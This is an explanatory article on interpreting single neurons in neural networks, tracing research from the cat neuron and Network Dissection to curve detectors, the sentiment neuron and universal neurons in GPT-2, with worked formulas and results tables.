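# Interpreting single neurons in neural networks: the Donald Trump neuron and the trouble with language models

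## What a neuron is and how researchers read one

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output using many small numerical units called neurons. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rules these neurons follow, adjusting them on examples until the output is good. Researchers then have to work out what each neuron does, and the oldest way is to study one neuron at a time to find what makes it respond. In image networks, researchers used this method to find neurons for recognisable things, most famously one for Donald Trump. In language models, the networks behind ChatGPT and Claude, most neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and much of the field moved on to other units of study. Since October 2026, researchers have been arguing over whether it moved on too soon.

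### One neuron in numbers

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron has three inputs, with weights 2, −4 and 0.5 and a bias of −0.5. On the inputs 1, 0.5 and 2, the sum is 2 − 2 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A common nonlinearity, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is 0.5. If the second input rises to 1, the sum drops to −1.5 and the activation is 0. Researchers say a neuron "fires" when its activation is far from zero.

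The weights work as a template, so the sum is higher when the input matches them better. Nobody decides what the template should detect, because training sets targets only for the network's final output. As Smolensky (1988) pointed out in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, training doesn't specify what values the units in between should have. Researchers must work out afterwards what meaning, if any, those units have.

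### Neurons inside a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it, so at any depth it holds the sum of everything added so far. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each token separately and contain the neurons.

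Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard form of what an MLP layer adds to the residual stream *x* at one token:

update = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Each row of the matrix W₁ holds the input weights of one neuron, and σ is the nonlinearity, which acts on each neuron's sum separately. Each column of W₂ belongs to one neuron too. If *a* stands for a neuron's activation and *v* for its column, the same formula reads

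update = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + b₂

The columns are the neurons' output vectors. Training fixes them, and after that only the activations change from text to text. A neuron with the output vector (0.2, −1, 0) and an activation of 0.5 adds (0.1, −0.5, 0) to the residual stream; at an activation of 5 it adds ten times as much of the same thing. So a neuron has two ends that one can study. Its input weights settle when it fires, and its output vector settles what the rest of the network receives when it does. (The formulas leave out a rescaling step that real models apply before each layer reads the stream.)

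Many recent models, Meta's Llama 3 among them, use a gated neuron, in a design known as SwiGLU. It has two sets of input weights, *g* for "gate" and *u* for "up", and multiplies two weighted sums:

activation = SiLU(g·x)(u·x)

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It is almost *z* for large positive *z* and almost zero for large negative *z*, and in between it dips to about −0.28.

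| Gate sum g·x | Up sum u·x | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

The gate mostly determines whether the neuron fires, and the up sum determines the sign. A ReLU neuron is either off or positive, but a gated neuron can also be negative, in which case it adds its output vector reversed. The same neuron can therefore fire on two different kinds of text and push the network in opposite directions on them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the gated neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd.

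### Ways to read a neuron

Barez and colleagues set three conditions for showing that a neuron stands for, for example, the word "blue", and no single method tests all three. The neuron's activation should be large whenever the current word is "blue", it should stay near zero otherwise, and changing it by hand should move the model's output towards or away from blue-related things.

Most studies start with top examples. The researcher runs a large dataset through the network, records the neuron's activation on every input, and looks at the twenty or so inputs with the highest activations. If all twenty contain "blue", a good first guess is that the neuron responds to "blue". This method is quick, but twenty examples out of millions don't show what happens at middling activations, where the neuron may be responding to something else. The result also depends on the dataset, as researchers working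 with the early language model BERT found. For a gated neuron, the list misses strongly negative activations unless the researcher looks at the lowest values too.

Another approach is to create an input that activates the neuron. For images, a program starts from noise, computes which small change to each pixel would raise the activation, makes that change, and repeats the process many times. This can help show which of several features that occur together activates the neuron. If the top examples all show blue birds against the sky, the synthetic image may contain feathers but no sky. Text is harder because words can't be changed by small amounts, so a program has to search through candidate words or a language model has to propose passages. Tigges and colleagues used this method to test descriptions of neurons. Given a short description of a neuron, a model wrote text that activated it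 more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. Such a result is strong evidence that the description captures what activates the neuron most strongly, but it gives little evidence about the neuron's ordinary behaviour. Synthetic images in particular can be unlike any input the network will ever receive.

Both methods concern the neuron's inputs. To learn whether the network uses the neuron, researchers ablate it, which means setting its activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measuring how much worse the network does. If predictions get worse only where the text is about colours, the neuron matters there. A null result is harder to interpret because other neurons may do the same job, or later layers may make up for the loss. Barez and colleagues list this last possibility, known as the "hydra effect", among the factors that determine how well such interventions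 work. A large effect shows that the network depends on the neuron, but not what it uses the neuron for.

Researchers can also do the reverse and force a neuron to fire. They fix its activation at a high value on text that would normally leave it inactive, then observe the output. If a model asked about the weather starts writing about sapphires and the sea, the neuron can cause the model to write about blue things. This doesn't show that the neuron has that effect at its normal strength, because a value far outside the usual range adds a very large vector to the residual stream and can disrupt later layers in ways unrelated to the neuron's usual role.

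The last method needs no data. A transformer's final step compares the residual stream with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, and a closer match makes the token more probable. Researchers can compare a neuron's output vector with the same stored vectors to list the tokens it directly makes more probable and those it makes less probable. When the neuron's activation is negative, the two lists swap. For a neuron near the end of the network, the lists come close to describing its effect. An early neuron acts mostly through later layers, so its lists can look like gibberish even if the neuron is important. The lists also don't show when the neuron fires.

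### Features, directions and the two kinds of neuron

Researchers usually call what a neuron stands for a feature, meaning a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is French". The term is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which would include "cat plus car", though that looks like a mixture of two features. The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding network has found and no chemist has named. They loosely settle on the third, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. It also makes the single neuron the ideal case, which not everyone would accept.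 Barez and colleagues instead define a feature as any geometric structure in a network's activations that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on it.

A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated ones. Features can seem unrelated when an observer misses the link between them. A neuron that fired on "knight", "bishop" and "castle" would seem to mix war, church and architecture to anyone who had not thought of chess. Tigges and colleagues point out that the label can depend on what one counts as a single concept. Before calling a neuron polysemantic, Barez and colleagues require a mixed list of examples and also evidence that intervening on the neuron affects the model's behaviour for both concepts.

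Features need not correspond to single neurons. They can also correspond to directions. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, or of residual stream coordinates, that researchers treat as one unit, such as 0.6 times neuron A plus 0.8 times neuron B. The classic evidence that directions can carry meaning comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as if one direction represented gender. A single neuron is a direction in which every weight but one is zero. Since there are infinitely many other directions, it is not obvious why those few should be special.

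### The rotation argument

In some layers, there is nothing special about individual neurons. For example, a hidden layer of two neurons without a nonlinearity might output (1, 0) for something red, (0, 1) for something square, and (1, 1) for a red square, so neuron 1 reads as "red" and neuron 2 as "square". If we rotate all these outputs by 45 degrees and change the next layer's weights to rotate them back first, the network's final output stays the same, but each neuron now responds to both redness and squareness.

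| Input | Before | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| square | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| red square | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

Neuron 2 now fires for both red things and square things, and neuron 1 does not fire for a red square. Yet the network's output is unchanged on every possible input, because Vh = (VR⁻¹)(Rh), where *h* is the hidden layer, *V* the next layer's original weights and *R* the rotation. Both versions compute the same function, so nothing in the design favours the readable one, and what neuron 1 means depends on an arbitrary choice of rotation. Elhage and colleagues make this argument for word embeddings, with any invertible matrix in place of the rotation.

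A ReLU on each neuron changes this. In the unrotated network it does nothing, because all the values in the "before" column are zero or above. In the rotated network it turns the square's (−0.71, 0.71) into (0, 0.71). Rotating that back gives (0.5, 0.5), or half red and half square, so the rotated network's output is now wrong. Some changes that don't mix neurons still preserve the network's function. One can renumber the neurons, or double a neuron's input weights and bias and halve its output vector. In a gated neuron, one can also flip the signs of *u* and the output vector together, so which pole counts as positive after training is arbitrary.

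Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a "privileged basis", and they reserve the word neuron for its axes. They say the nonlinearity encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Without the nonlinearity, asking what a neuron means would hardly make sense. A network may benefit from storing more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition, and then the features can't each have their own axis.

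*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) gives some experimental support for the incentive. Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them, on standard sets of small images. Bird replaced the usual nonlinearity with versions that act along directions other than the neurons' own axes, then swept a narrow cone around through the space of activations and measured the share of images inside it at each angle. After training, but not before, the share rose whenever the cone passed one of the chosen directions. The images did not cluster along the neurons' own axes when the nonlinearity acted along other directions. So the nonlinearity does pull representations towards its axes, at least in small networks from which Bird had removed most other influences. The pull was uneven, with up to about 90 per cent of the images in the cone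 in some planes and almost none in many others. Bird also grants that clustering alone does not show that a direction has a meaning, although some of these networks did contain neurons specific to one recognisable category.

In practice, the coordinates of the residual stream are not arbitrary, although the same reasoning suggests they should be, since no nonlinearity acts on them one at a time. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attributed this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its adjustments separately for each coordinate. The rotation argument applies only to the network's design, and training can still favor particular coordinates.

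### The older view: concepts spread over many units

Long before this, researchers had reasons to expect that single units would be hard to read. The main statement of those reasons is *Distributed Representations*, a chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), a two-volume collection on neural networks as models of the mind. The chapter contrasts a local representation, with one unit for each thing, with a distributed one, in which each thing is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns.

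Hinton and colleagues argue for distributed representations because of how they affect learning. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. In a distributed network, this means adjusting the connections of all the units active for "chimpanzee". Many of those units are also active for "gorilla", so the network becomes more likely to infer that gorillas like onions too. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections remove the fact from the part of the pattern that all apes share and leave it on the part specific to chimpanzees. If each animal had its own unit, the fact would stay on the chimpanzee unit unless some further process spread it. Hinton and colleagues also warn that if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern, the sense of understanding that comes from matching each unit to one concept can be an illusion.

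Smolensky wrote a chapter for the same collection on how to interpret units. In the 1988 article, he rejected the hypothesis that a unit means roughly what a word means. He argued that concepts are "complex patterns of activity over many units", and that the units lie below the level of concepts.

This still allows for readable neurons. Hinton and colleagues say that active units stand for "microfeatures" of a thing. Smolensky cites a model of English past tenses that represents the verb "go" as a large pattern over units for properties such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Such a unit is finer-grained than a word, but it has a definite meaning that a phonetician could read.

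Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, a note named after the 1986 chapter, separates the two ideas with an example from neuroscience. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen combinations. A local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each combination. A compositional code needs eight, one for each colour and one for each shape. A green square is then spread over two neurons, as in the older view, yet each neuron is monosemantic. A dense code needs only four neurons, because four on-off units have sixteen settings. Each neuron is on for eight of the sixteen coloured shapes, and if the settings are assigned at random, those eight have nothing in common that a reader could find in a list of top examples.

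## The cat neuron and other early finds in image networks

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Google and Stanford University trained a very large network on unlabeled still frames from YouTube videos. They wanted to know whether this could produce a "grandmother neuron", an informal name in neuroscience for a brain cell that responds to one category of thing, or even to one person. After training, they found one neuron that responded to human faces and another that responded to cats.

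The training set contained 10 million colour images, each 200 pixels square and taken from a different video. The network was a nine-layer autoencoder with a billion adjustable weights, more than ten times as many as other large networks of the time. A penalty during training kept most of its activations small. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

Le and colleagues tested every neuron for how well it detected faces, because a trained network doesn't label its neurons. They used 37,000 test images, 13,026 of faces and the rest of random objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each neuron, they tried twenty thresholds between its lowest and highest activation, counted an image as a face if the activation passed the threshold, and kept the best accuracy. They did the same for cats and for human bodies, with the same proportion of positive images.

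| Detector | Faces | Cats | Human bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best neuron before training | 67.0% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Best of 100,000 simple filters | 74.0% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
| Best neuron after training | 81.7% | 74.6% | 76.8% |

The simple filters were patches from the training images that a program compared directly with each test image. The cat neuron beat the best filter by about seven percentage points and always answering "no" by about ten, so it was a real but rather poor cat detector. Le and colleagues chose each best neuron on the same images used to score it, which inflates its score, although the filters had the same advantage. In their best control, they removed every training image in which a standard program found a face and retrained the network. The best neuron's accuracy on faces fell to 72.5 per cent, slightly below that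 of the best simple filter, so the face neuron depended on the faces in the training data.

Le and colleagues also looked at the 48 test images that activated the face neuron most, and computed a synthetic image to activate it as strongly as possible. Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal had described the second method for deep networks in a 2009 technical report. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus added a method that works backwards from an activation to the parts of the image responsible for it. They applied it to AlexNet, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. According to Barez and colleagues, Zeiler and Fergus found that early layers detected edges and deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns.

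AlexNet and most of the other networks in this section are convolutional. In a convolutional network, a neuron's template slides across the image and produces a grid of activations, one for each position. Researchers call this grid an activation map and usually treat the template and its map as a single unit.

### Random directions and Network Dissection

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, including Erhan and Fergus, soon raised an objection in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They collected the top examples for single units in the usual way, then did the same for random directions in the same layer. On handwritten digits, one unit favoured digits with a diagonal straight stroke, and one random direction favoured digits with a loop at the lower left. On ImageNet photographs, too, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit. They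 concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, and that the units are no better a place to look for it than any other set of directions.

If that were true in general, the face neuron would not be special. But the evidence was a visual impression of short rows of images, with no count or independent raters. Some image must lie furthest along any direction, and the images next to it may well look similar, so a coherent row may be easy to get.

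*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced visual impressions of what a neuron detects with a score. It used Broden, a dataset that merges several collections of labelled images and covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For most concepts the labels mark the exact pixels, so the dataset records both that a picture contains a dog and where the dog is.

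They ran every image through the network and recorded each unit's activation map. For each unit they found the value that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in all images. They enlarged the map to the size of the picture and kept the regions above that value, which gave a mask of the places where the unit fires strongly. Then they compared the mask with the labels for each concept, over the whole dataset:

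overlap score = pixels in both mask and label / pixels in at least one of them

Suppose a unit's masks cover 10,000 pixels, the "dog" labels cover 20,000, and 3,000 pixels are in both. The score is 3,000 / 27,000, or about 0.11. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04. If several concepts passed, they kept the one with the highest score.

That cut-off is low. Two areas of equal size reach it when they share about 8 per cent of their pixels. It is low partly because every mask covers half a per cent of the positions, whatever the unit detects. If a concept fills 5 per cent of the pictures, a unit that fires strongly only on that concept still can't score above 0.1. Some units scored well above the cut-off. On their project page, Bau and colleagues show units from ResNet, a deeper network than AlexNet, that score 0.22 for dogs and 0.29 for trains.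 They also report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

To check the labels, they turned to human raters. The network was an AlexNet that classifies scenes such as kitchens and coasts. People had written a short description of each unit from its top image patches, and raters judged whether the description was valid. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, break down the units that passed by layer and type. (The table leaves out the smaller groups for materials, parts and scenes.)

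| Layer | Units | Units with a valid description | Colour | Texture | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 22 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 109 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 127 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 114 |

By this measure, about three quarters of the units in the last convolutional layer were readable, and most of those responded to objects, although the network's task was to name scenes. The automatic labels were less reliable than descriptions written by people. For the readable units, raters accepted 37 per cent of the automatic labels in the first layer and 71 per cent in the fifth, compared with 82 and 91 per cent of the human descriptions.

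Bau and colleagues then tested the claim about random directions by applying a random rotation to the 256 units of the fifth layer. As in the earlier example of the red square, this mixes the units without changing what the network can do. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, though it should have stayed about the same if most directions were equally meaningful. In tests with rotations of different sizes, the number declined steadily as the rotation grew.

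Zhou and colleagues also compared the best unit for a concept with the best direction for it after rotation. For heads, the rotated direction's top images looked highly consistent, but the direction scored lower than the unit over the whole dataset. This mismatch probably misled Szegedy and colleagues. Their claim may still hold better for some layers than for others, since the rotation test covered a convolutional layer. In the fully connected layers above, where every neuron receives input from the whole picture, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes units that seem to represent "an amalgam of different types of images", such as a yellow dog with a bathtub.

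The kind of training also affected what the units detected. A network that learned to colour in black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its inputs contained no colour. Batch normalisation, a rescaling step that speeds up training, considerably reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its representation more freely during training. Yet the network with batch normalisation was slightly more accurate than the one without, at 50.5 against 50.0 per cent. Good performance evidently did not require readable units, and it remained unclear how much the network used them.

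### Whether the readable units matter

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablation. They gave each unit a selectivity score:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

Here *m* is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and *r* is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 9 on pictures of ships and 1 on everything else scores 0.8, while one that fires equally for all classes scores 0. They then ablated the units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's score.

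In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage caused by removing it (a correlation of 0.095). In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Removing selective units from a larger network for ImageNet also caused no extra damage. Morcos and colleagues also found that, among 200 networks with the same design and data, those that did best on new images were less impaired by the loss of units. They suggested that good networks depend less on single units, and that the selective units researchers often displayed may not be needed.

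Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 50 points in one lowers the overall figure by only 0.14, so an average over classes hides nearly all of a specialised unit's effect.

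For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Some of those drops could be due to chance, because each class had 200 test images and the drop was measured on the worst-hit of 365 classes. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because removing a random direction did less concentrated damage than removing a unit. Zhou and colleagues also found that a unit's selectivity predicted the damage to its worst-hit class, though it hadn't predicted the overall damage. Removing the ten most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing ten random units made almost no difference.

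So both sets of measurements can be right, and I think the reply answers the objection for trained networks, but it doesn't show that networks have to be built this way. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablation can only test whether a finished network uses its selective units, and that spare copies of the same information can hide even that. They instead trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results show that networks don't need to learn class selectivity and that learning it can make them worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found signs, however, that selectivity matters in the first passes through the training data.

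Class selectivity is also a narrow measure of how readable a unit is. Morcos and colleagues say they did not examine selectivity for features other than classes. A unit that detects curves would get a low score because curves occur in pictures of almost everything, but its meaning could still be clear. There is some evidence that such units matter more. *Selectivity considered harmful* cites a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units tuned to line orientation hurt accuracy more than removing units with little such tuning.

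### Curve detectors

The most thorough study of single neurons in an image network concerns units that detect curves. It is part of the Circuits project, which researchers at OpenAI introduced with the proposal that one could understand a network neuron by neuron and connection by connection. *Zoom In*, the project's opening essay (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), describes a field divided between people who thought the existence of meaningful neurons almost too obvious to discuss and people who thought the reported cases were mistakes. Curves were a useful test case because they are only slightly more complex than edges, which nearly everyone accepted that neurons could detect, and because a researcher can draw as many of them as an experiment needs.

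Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, a Google image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Each neuron responds to curves at a particular angle. They separated several claims that people tend to combine when they call a neuron a curve detector. They claimed that curves themselves make each neuron fire, rather than something that often appears alongside curves, and that each responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. They also claimed that each neuron has no important second function, and that the ten together cover all orientations.

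To test the first claim, the researchers optimised images to activate these neurons. They always got curves, even when they pushed the program to produce varied results. If the neurons responded to something that merely accompanies curves, that would probably have appeared instead. To test the second claim, they used simple computer-drawn curves. At the right angle, these raised the activation of one neuron, 3b:379, to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and colour made little difference. To test the claim about orientation, they rotated photographs that activated one neuron. As its activation fell, the neuron for the next angle began to fire.

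The claim that the neuron has no second function is the hardest to establish, because top examples show only the strongest activations. Cammarata drew more than 800 images evenly from the whole range of 3b:379's activations. Without seeing the activations, he sorted the images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. The strongest activations reliably came from curves. But strong activations are very rare, and the neuron is inactive about 89 per cent of the time, so the researchers weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs. With that weighting, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the neuron's total output.

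That leaves 45 per cent for images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. The researchers attribute this to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Tracing the activation back through the previous layer gave some support to the first explanation, revealing faint curves that he had missed in many of the images. This is still the weakest part of the case, because it uses the neuron's own inputs to help decide which images contain a curve. The neurons are also fragile, because a barely visible change in a drawing may shift their activation by several standard deviations.

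The remaining evidence comes from the weights and doesn't depend on anyone's labels. Each curve detector takes its input mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers, with positive weights laid out along the shape of the curve. Later neurons for circles and spirals take input from the curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the same group set the weights of a small network by hand to follow this scheme, without any training. Its curve neurons responded to drawn curves of many sizes and angles roughly as the learned ones did. That would be surprising if the group had misunderstood what the neurons compute.

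I find the case for these ten neurons convincing, but it took months of work, and the neurons sit close to the input, where features are simple. The same network also has a unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Later work on InceptionV1 suggests that studying units one at a time isn't enough to understand even its early layers. Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which search for meaningful directions across many neurons, on those layers and found that at least some neurons nobody had been able to interpret contribute to understandable features.

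### Testing units on people

By 2023 image networks had grown far larger than InceptionV1, and there was reason to hope their units would be clearer, since a network with more neurons has less need to use one neuron for several purposes. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with more than 1,900 online participants, who gave over 130,000 answers about 767 randomly chosen units in nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million images using the same approach as CLIP, the model with the Donald Trump neuron.

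Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, and then chose which of two new images activates it more. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. With real photographs as the examples, participants were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network, though they scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for all nine networks, even though researchers had spent years refining the method for making them, mostly on GoogLeNet.

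This may not conflict with Network Dissection, which had found more distinct detectors in deeper networks. Those networks also tend to have more units in the layer that Bau and colleagues examined, so the number of detectors could rise even if the average unit, which Zimmermann and colleagues measured, became no clearer.

The test was also easier than the score of 80 per cent suggests. Participants did not have to say what a unit detects, and a unit that responded to both cats and cars could pass if the nine examples included some of each. The two new images came from the very top and bottom of the unit's activation range, and performance dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues chose images with less extreme activations.

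## The sentiment neuron and other language neurons with one job

The first clear examples in language came from recurrent networks, the standard design for text before transformers. A recurrent network reads text one piece at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained such networks to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel, then looked at how single units responded as the networks read.

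They mostly studied LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), in which each unit has a memory cell:

new value = f × old value + i × g

Here *g* is a proposed change, and *f* and *i* are "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every character. If *f* stays near 1 and *i* near 0, the cell holds its value. The gates act on each cell separately, so the rotation argument doesn't apply and there is some reason to look at single cells.

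One cell's value started high on each line and fell with every character until the line break. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the condition of an "if" statement, and another grew stronger with deeper indentation in code. The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training adjusted the weights using only 100 characters of history. Karpathy and colleagues suppose that the cell learned from shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones.

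The networks clearly used this kind of information. The best LSTM was much better at predicting closing brackets than a model that sees only the last 20 characters. It was also much better at predicting line breaks, which come about every 70 characters in the novel. This shows that the network kept track of line length, but Karpathy and colleagues report no ablations of single cells, so it doesn't show that the network relied on the cell they displayed. They also don't count the readable cells. Karpathy, picking them out by eye, informally estimated that they make up about 5 per cent of the cells in networks of this kind.

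### The sentiment neuron

A cell that tracks quotation marks is only slightly more abstract than an edge detector, because the marks are visible in the text. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a unit that tracks sentiment, which is more abstract. At OpenAI, they trained a recurrent network with one layer of 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network processed the 38 billion bytes of text once, which took about a month on four graphics processors. It was trained only to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) and was never given labels for whether a review was favourable.

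Radford and colleagues wanted to know whether the network's state would be useful for other tasks. They ran labelled reviews through the network, recorded the final values of all 4,096 units, and trained a simple classifier that multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results. A penalty pushed most of the weights towards zero. On a standard set of sentences from film reviews, the classifier was 91.8 per cent accurate, against 90.2 per cent for the best earlier system, and it needed only a few hundred labelled examples to beat all earlier results. The penalty helped most when labels were scarce, which suggested that few units mattered. When they inspected the weights, one unit stood out.

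"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" tested the sentiment neuron alone on IMDB film reviews, classifying a review as positive if the neuron's final value was above a threshold.

| Method | Accuracy on IMDB reviews |
|---|---|
| Earlier classifier using counts of short word sequences | 91.87% |
| Sentiment unit alone | 92.30% |
| All 4,096 units | 92.88% |
| Best method at the time | 94.09% |

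The unit's values at the end of each review formed two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones. Within a review, its value rose and fell with the tone of the passage.

Radford and colleagues also held the unit at +1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews. At +1 it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 lines such as "A waste of time and money." The control was imperfect, and one negative sample opens with "Great little item" before a complaint about fitting it to a crib. Radford and colleagues suggest that this reflects the training data, which has over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. The unit plainly influenced what the network wrote, but it's hard to say how strongly, because the paper shows samples without a count.

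Radford and colleagues also concluded from the 0.58-point gap between using one unit and using all of them that the unit held almost everything the network had kept about sentiment. That doesn't follow, because other units could hold the same information. *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) reports that removing the unit barely affected a classifier and could even improve it. A classifier that used 100 random units did better than one that used only the sentiment unit. So information about sentiment was concentrated in one unit and also spread over many others. Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the network's final state depends heavily on how a text ends, a weakness that Radford and colleagues had suspected when they moved from sentences to whole documents.

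Radford and colleagues did not establish why the unit arose. They thought it likely that tone is a strong clue to what comes next in a review, and that the gates may encourage features to line up with units. Tracking a shopper's opinion so precisely would be less useful for a network trained on novels. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* found that one direction in activation space captures most of the sentiment in later language models, which is a weaker result than finding it in one neuron.

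### Neurons that recur across copies of GPT-2

A transformer has no memory cells, and it recalculates its neurons' activations at every token. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for interpretable neurons in transformers without choosing a concept in advance. They reasoned that if several networks learn the same neuron independently, it probably does something useful and is more likely to be monosemantic. They used five versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 with the same design and training data but different random seeds, which set the starting weights.

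They ran 100 million tokens through all five copies. For each neuron in the first copy, they searched each of the others for the neuron whose activations correlated with it most closely. Some neuron will match fairly well by luck, so they repeated the search after mixing the neurons of each layer with a random, roughly rotation-like matrix, and subtracted the result:

excess correlation = average best match − average best match after mixing

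If a neuron's best matches average 0.85 and the mixed layers give 0.25, the excess is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they say no threshold is principled. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met this threshold, a little over 1 per cent. The share was similar in a small model from Pythia, a family of open models made for research, and about 4 per cent in the small GPT-2.

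The universal neurons were mostly inactive and occasionally fired strongly, as expected of a detector for one thing. The sums feeding a typical non-universal neuron roughly followed a bell curve. To sort the universal neurons into types, the researchers wrote several hundred automatic tests, each of which gave every token a yes-or-no label, such as whether it "contains a digit". A neuron's score on a test was the share of its variance explained by the label. A neuron that always outputs 3 after a comma and 0 elsewhere would score 1 on "the previous token contains a comma".

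| Type | What activates it |
|---|---|
| Word | One particular word or part of a word |
| Letter | A single letter, and more weakly tokens that begin with it |
| Previous token | Any token that follows, for example, a comma |
| Position | Certain distances from the start of the text |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals or verb forms |
| Topic | Medical text, or places in Canada |

Word neurons were the most common type and appeared mainly in the first two layers. There were letter neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Some topic neurons responded to any text not in English, much like the French neuron that Gurnee and others had described a year earlier.

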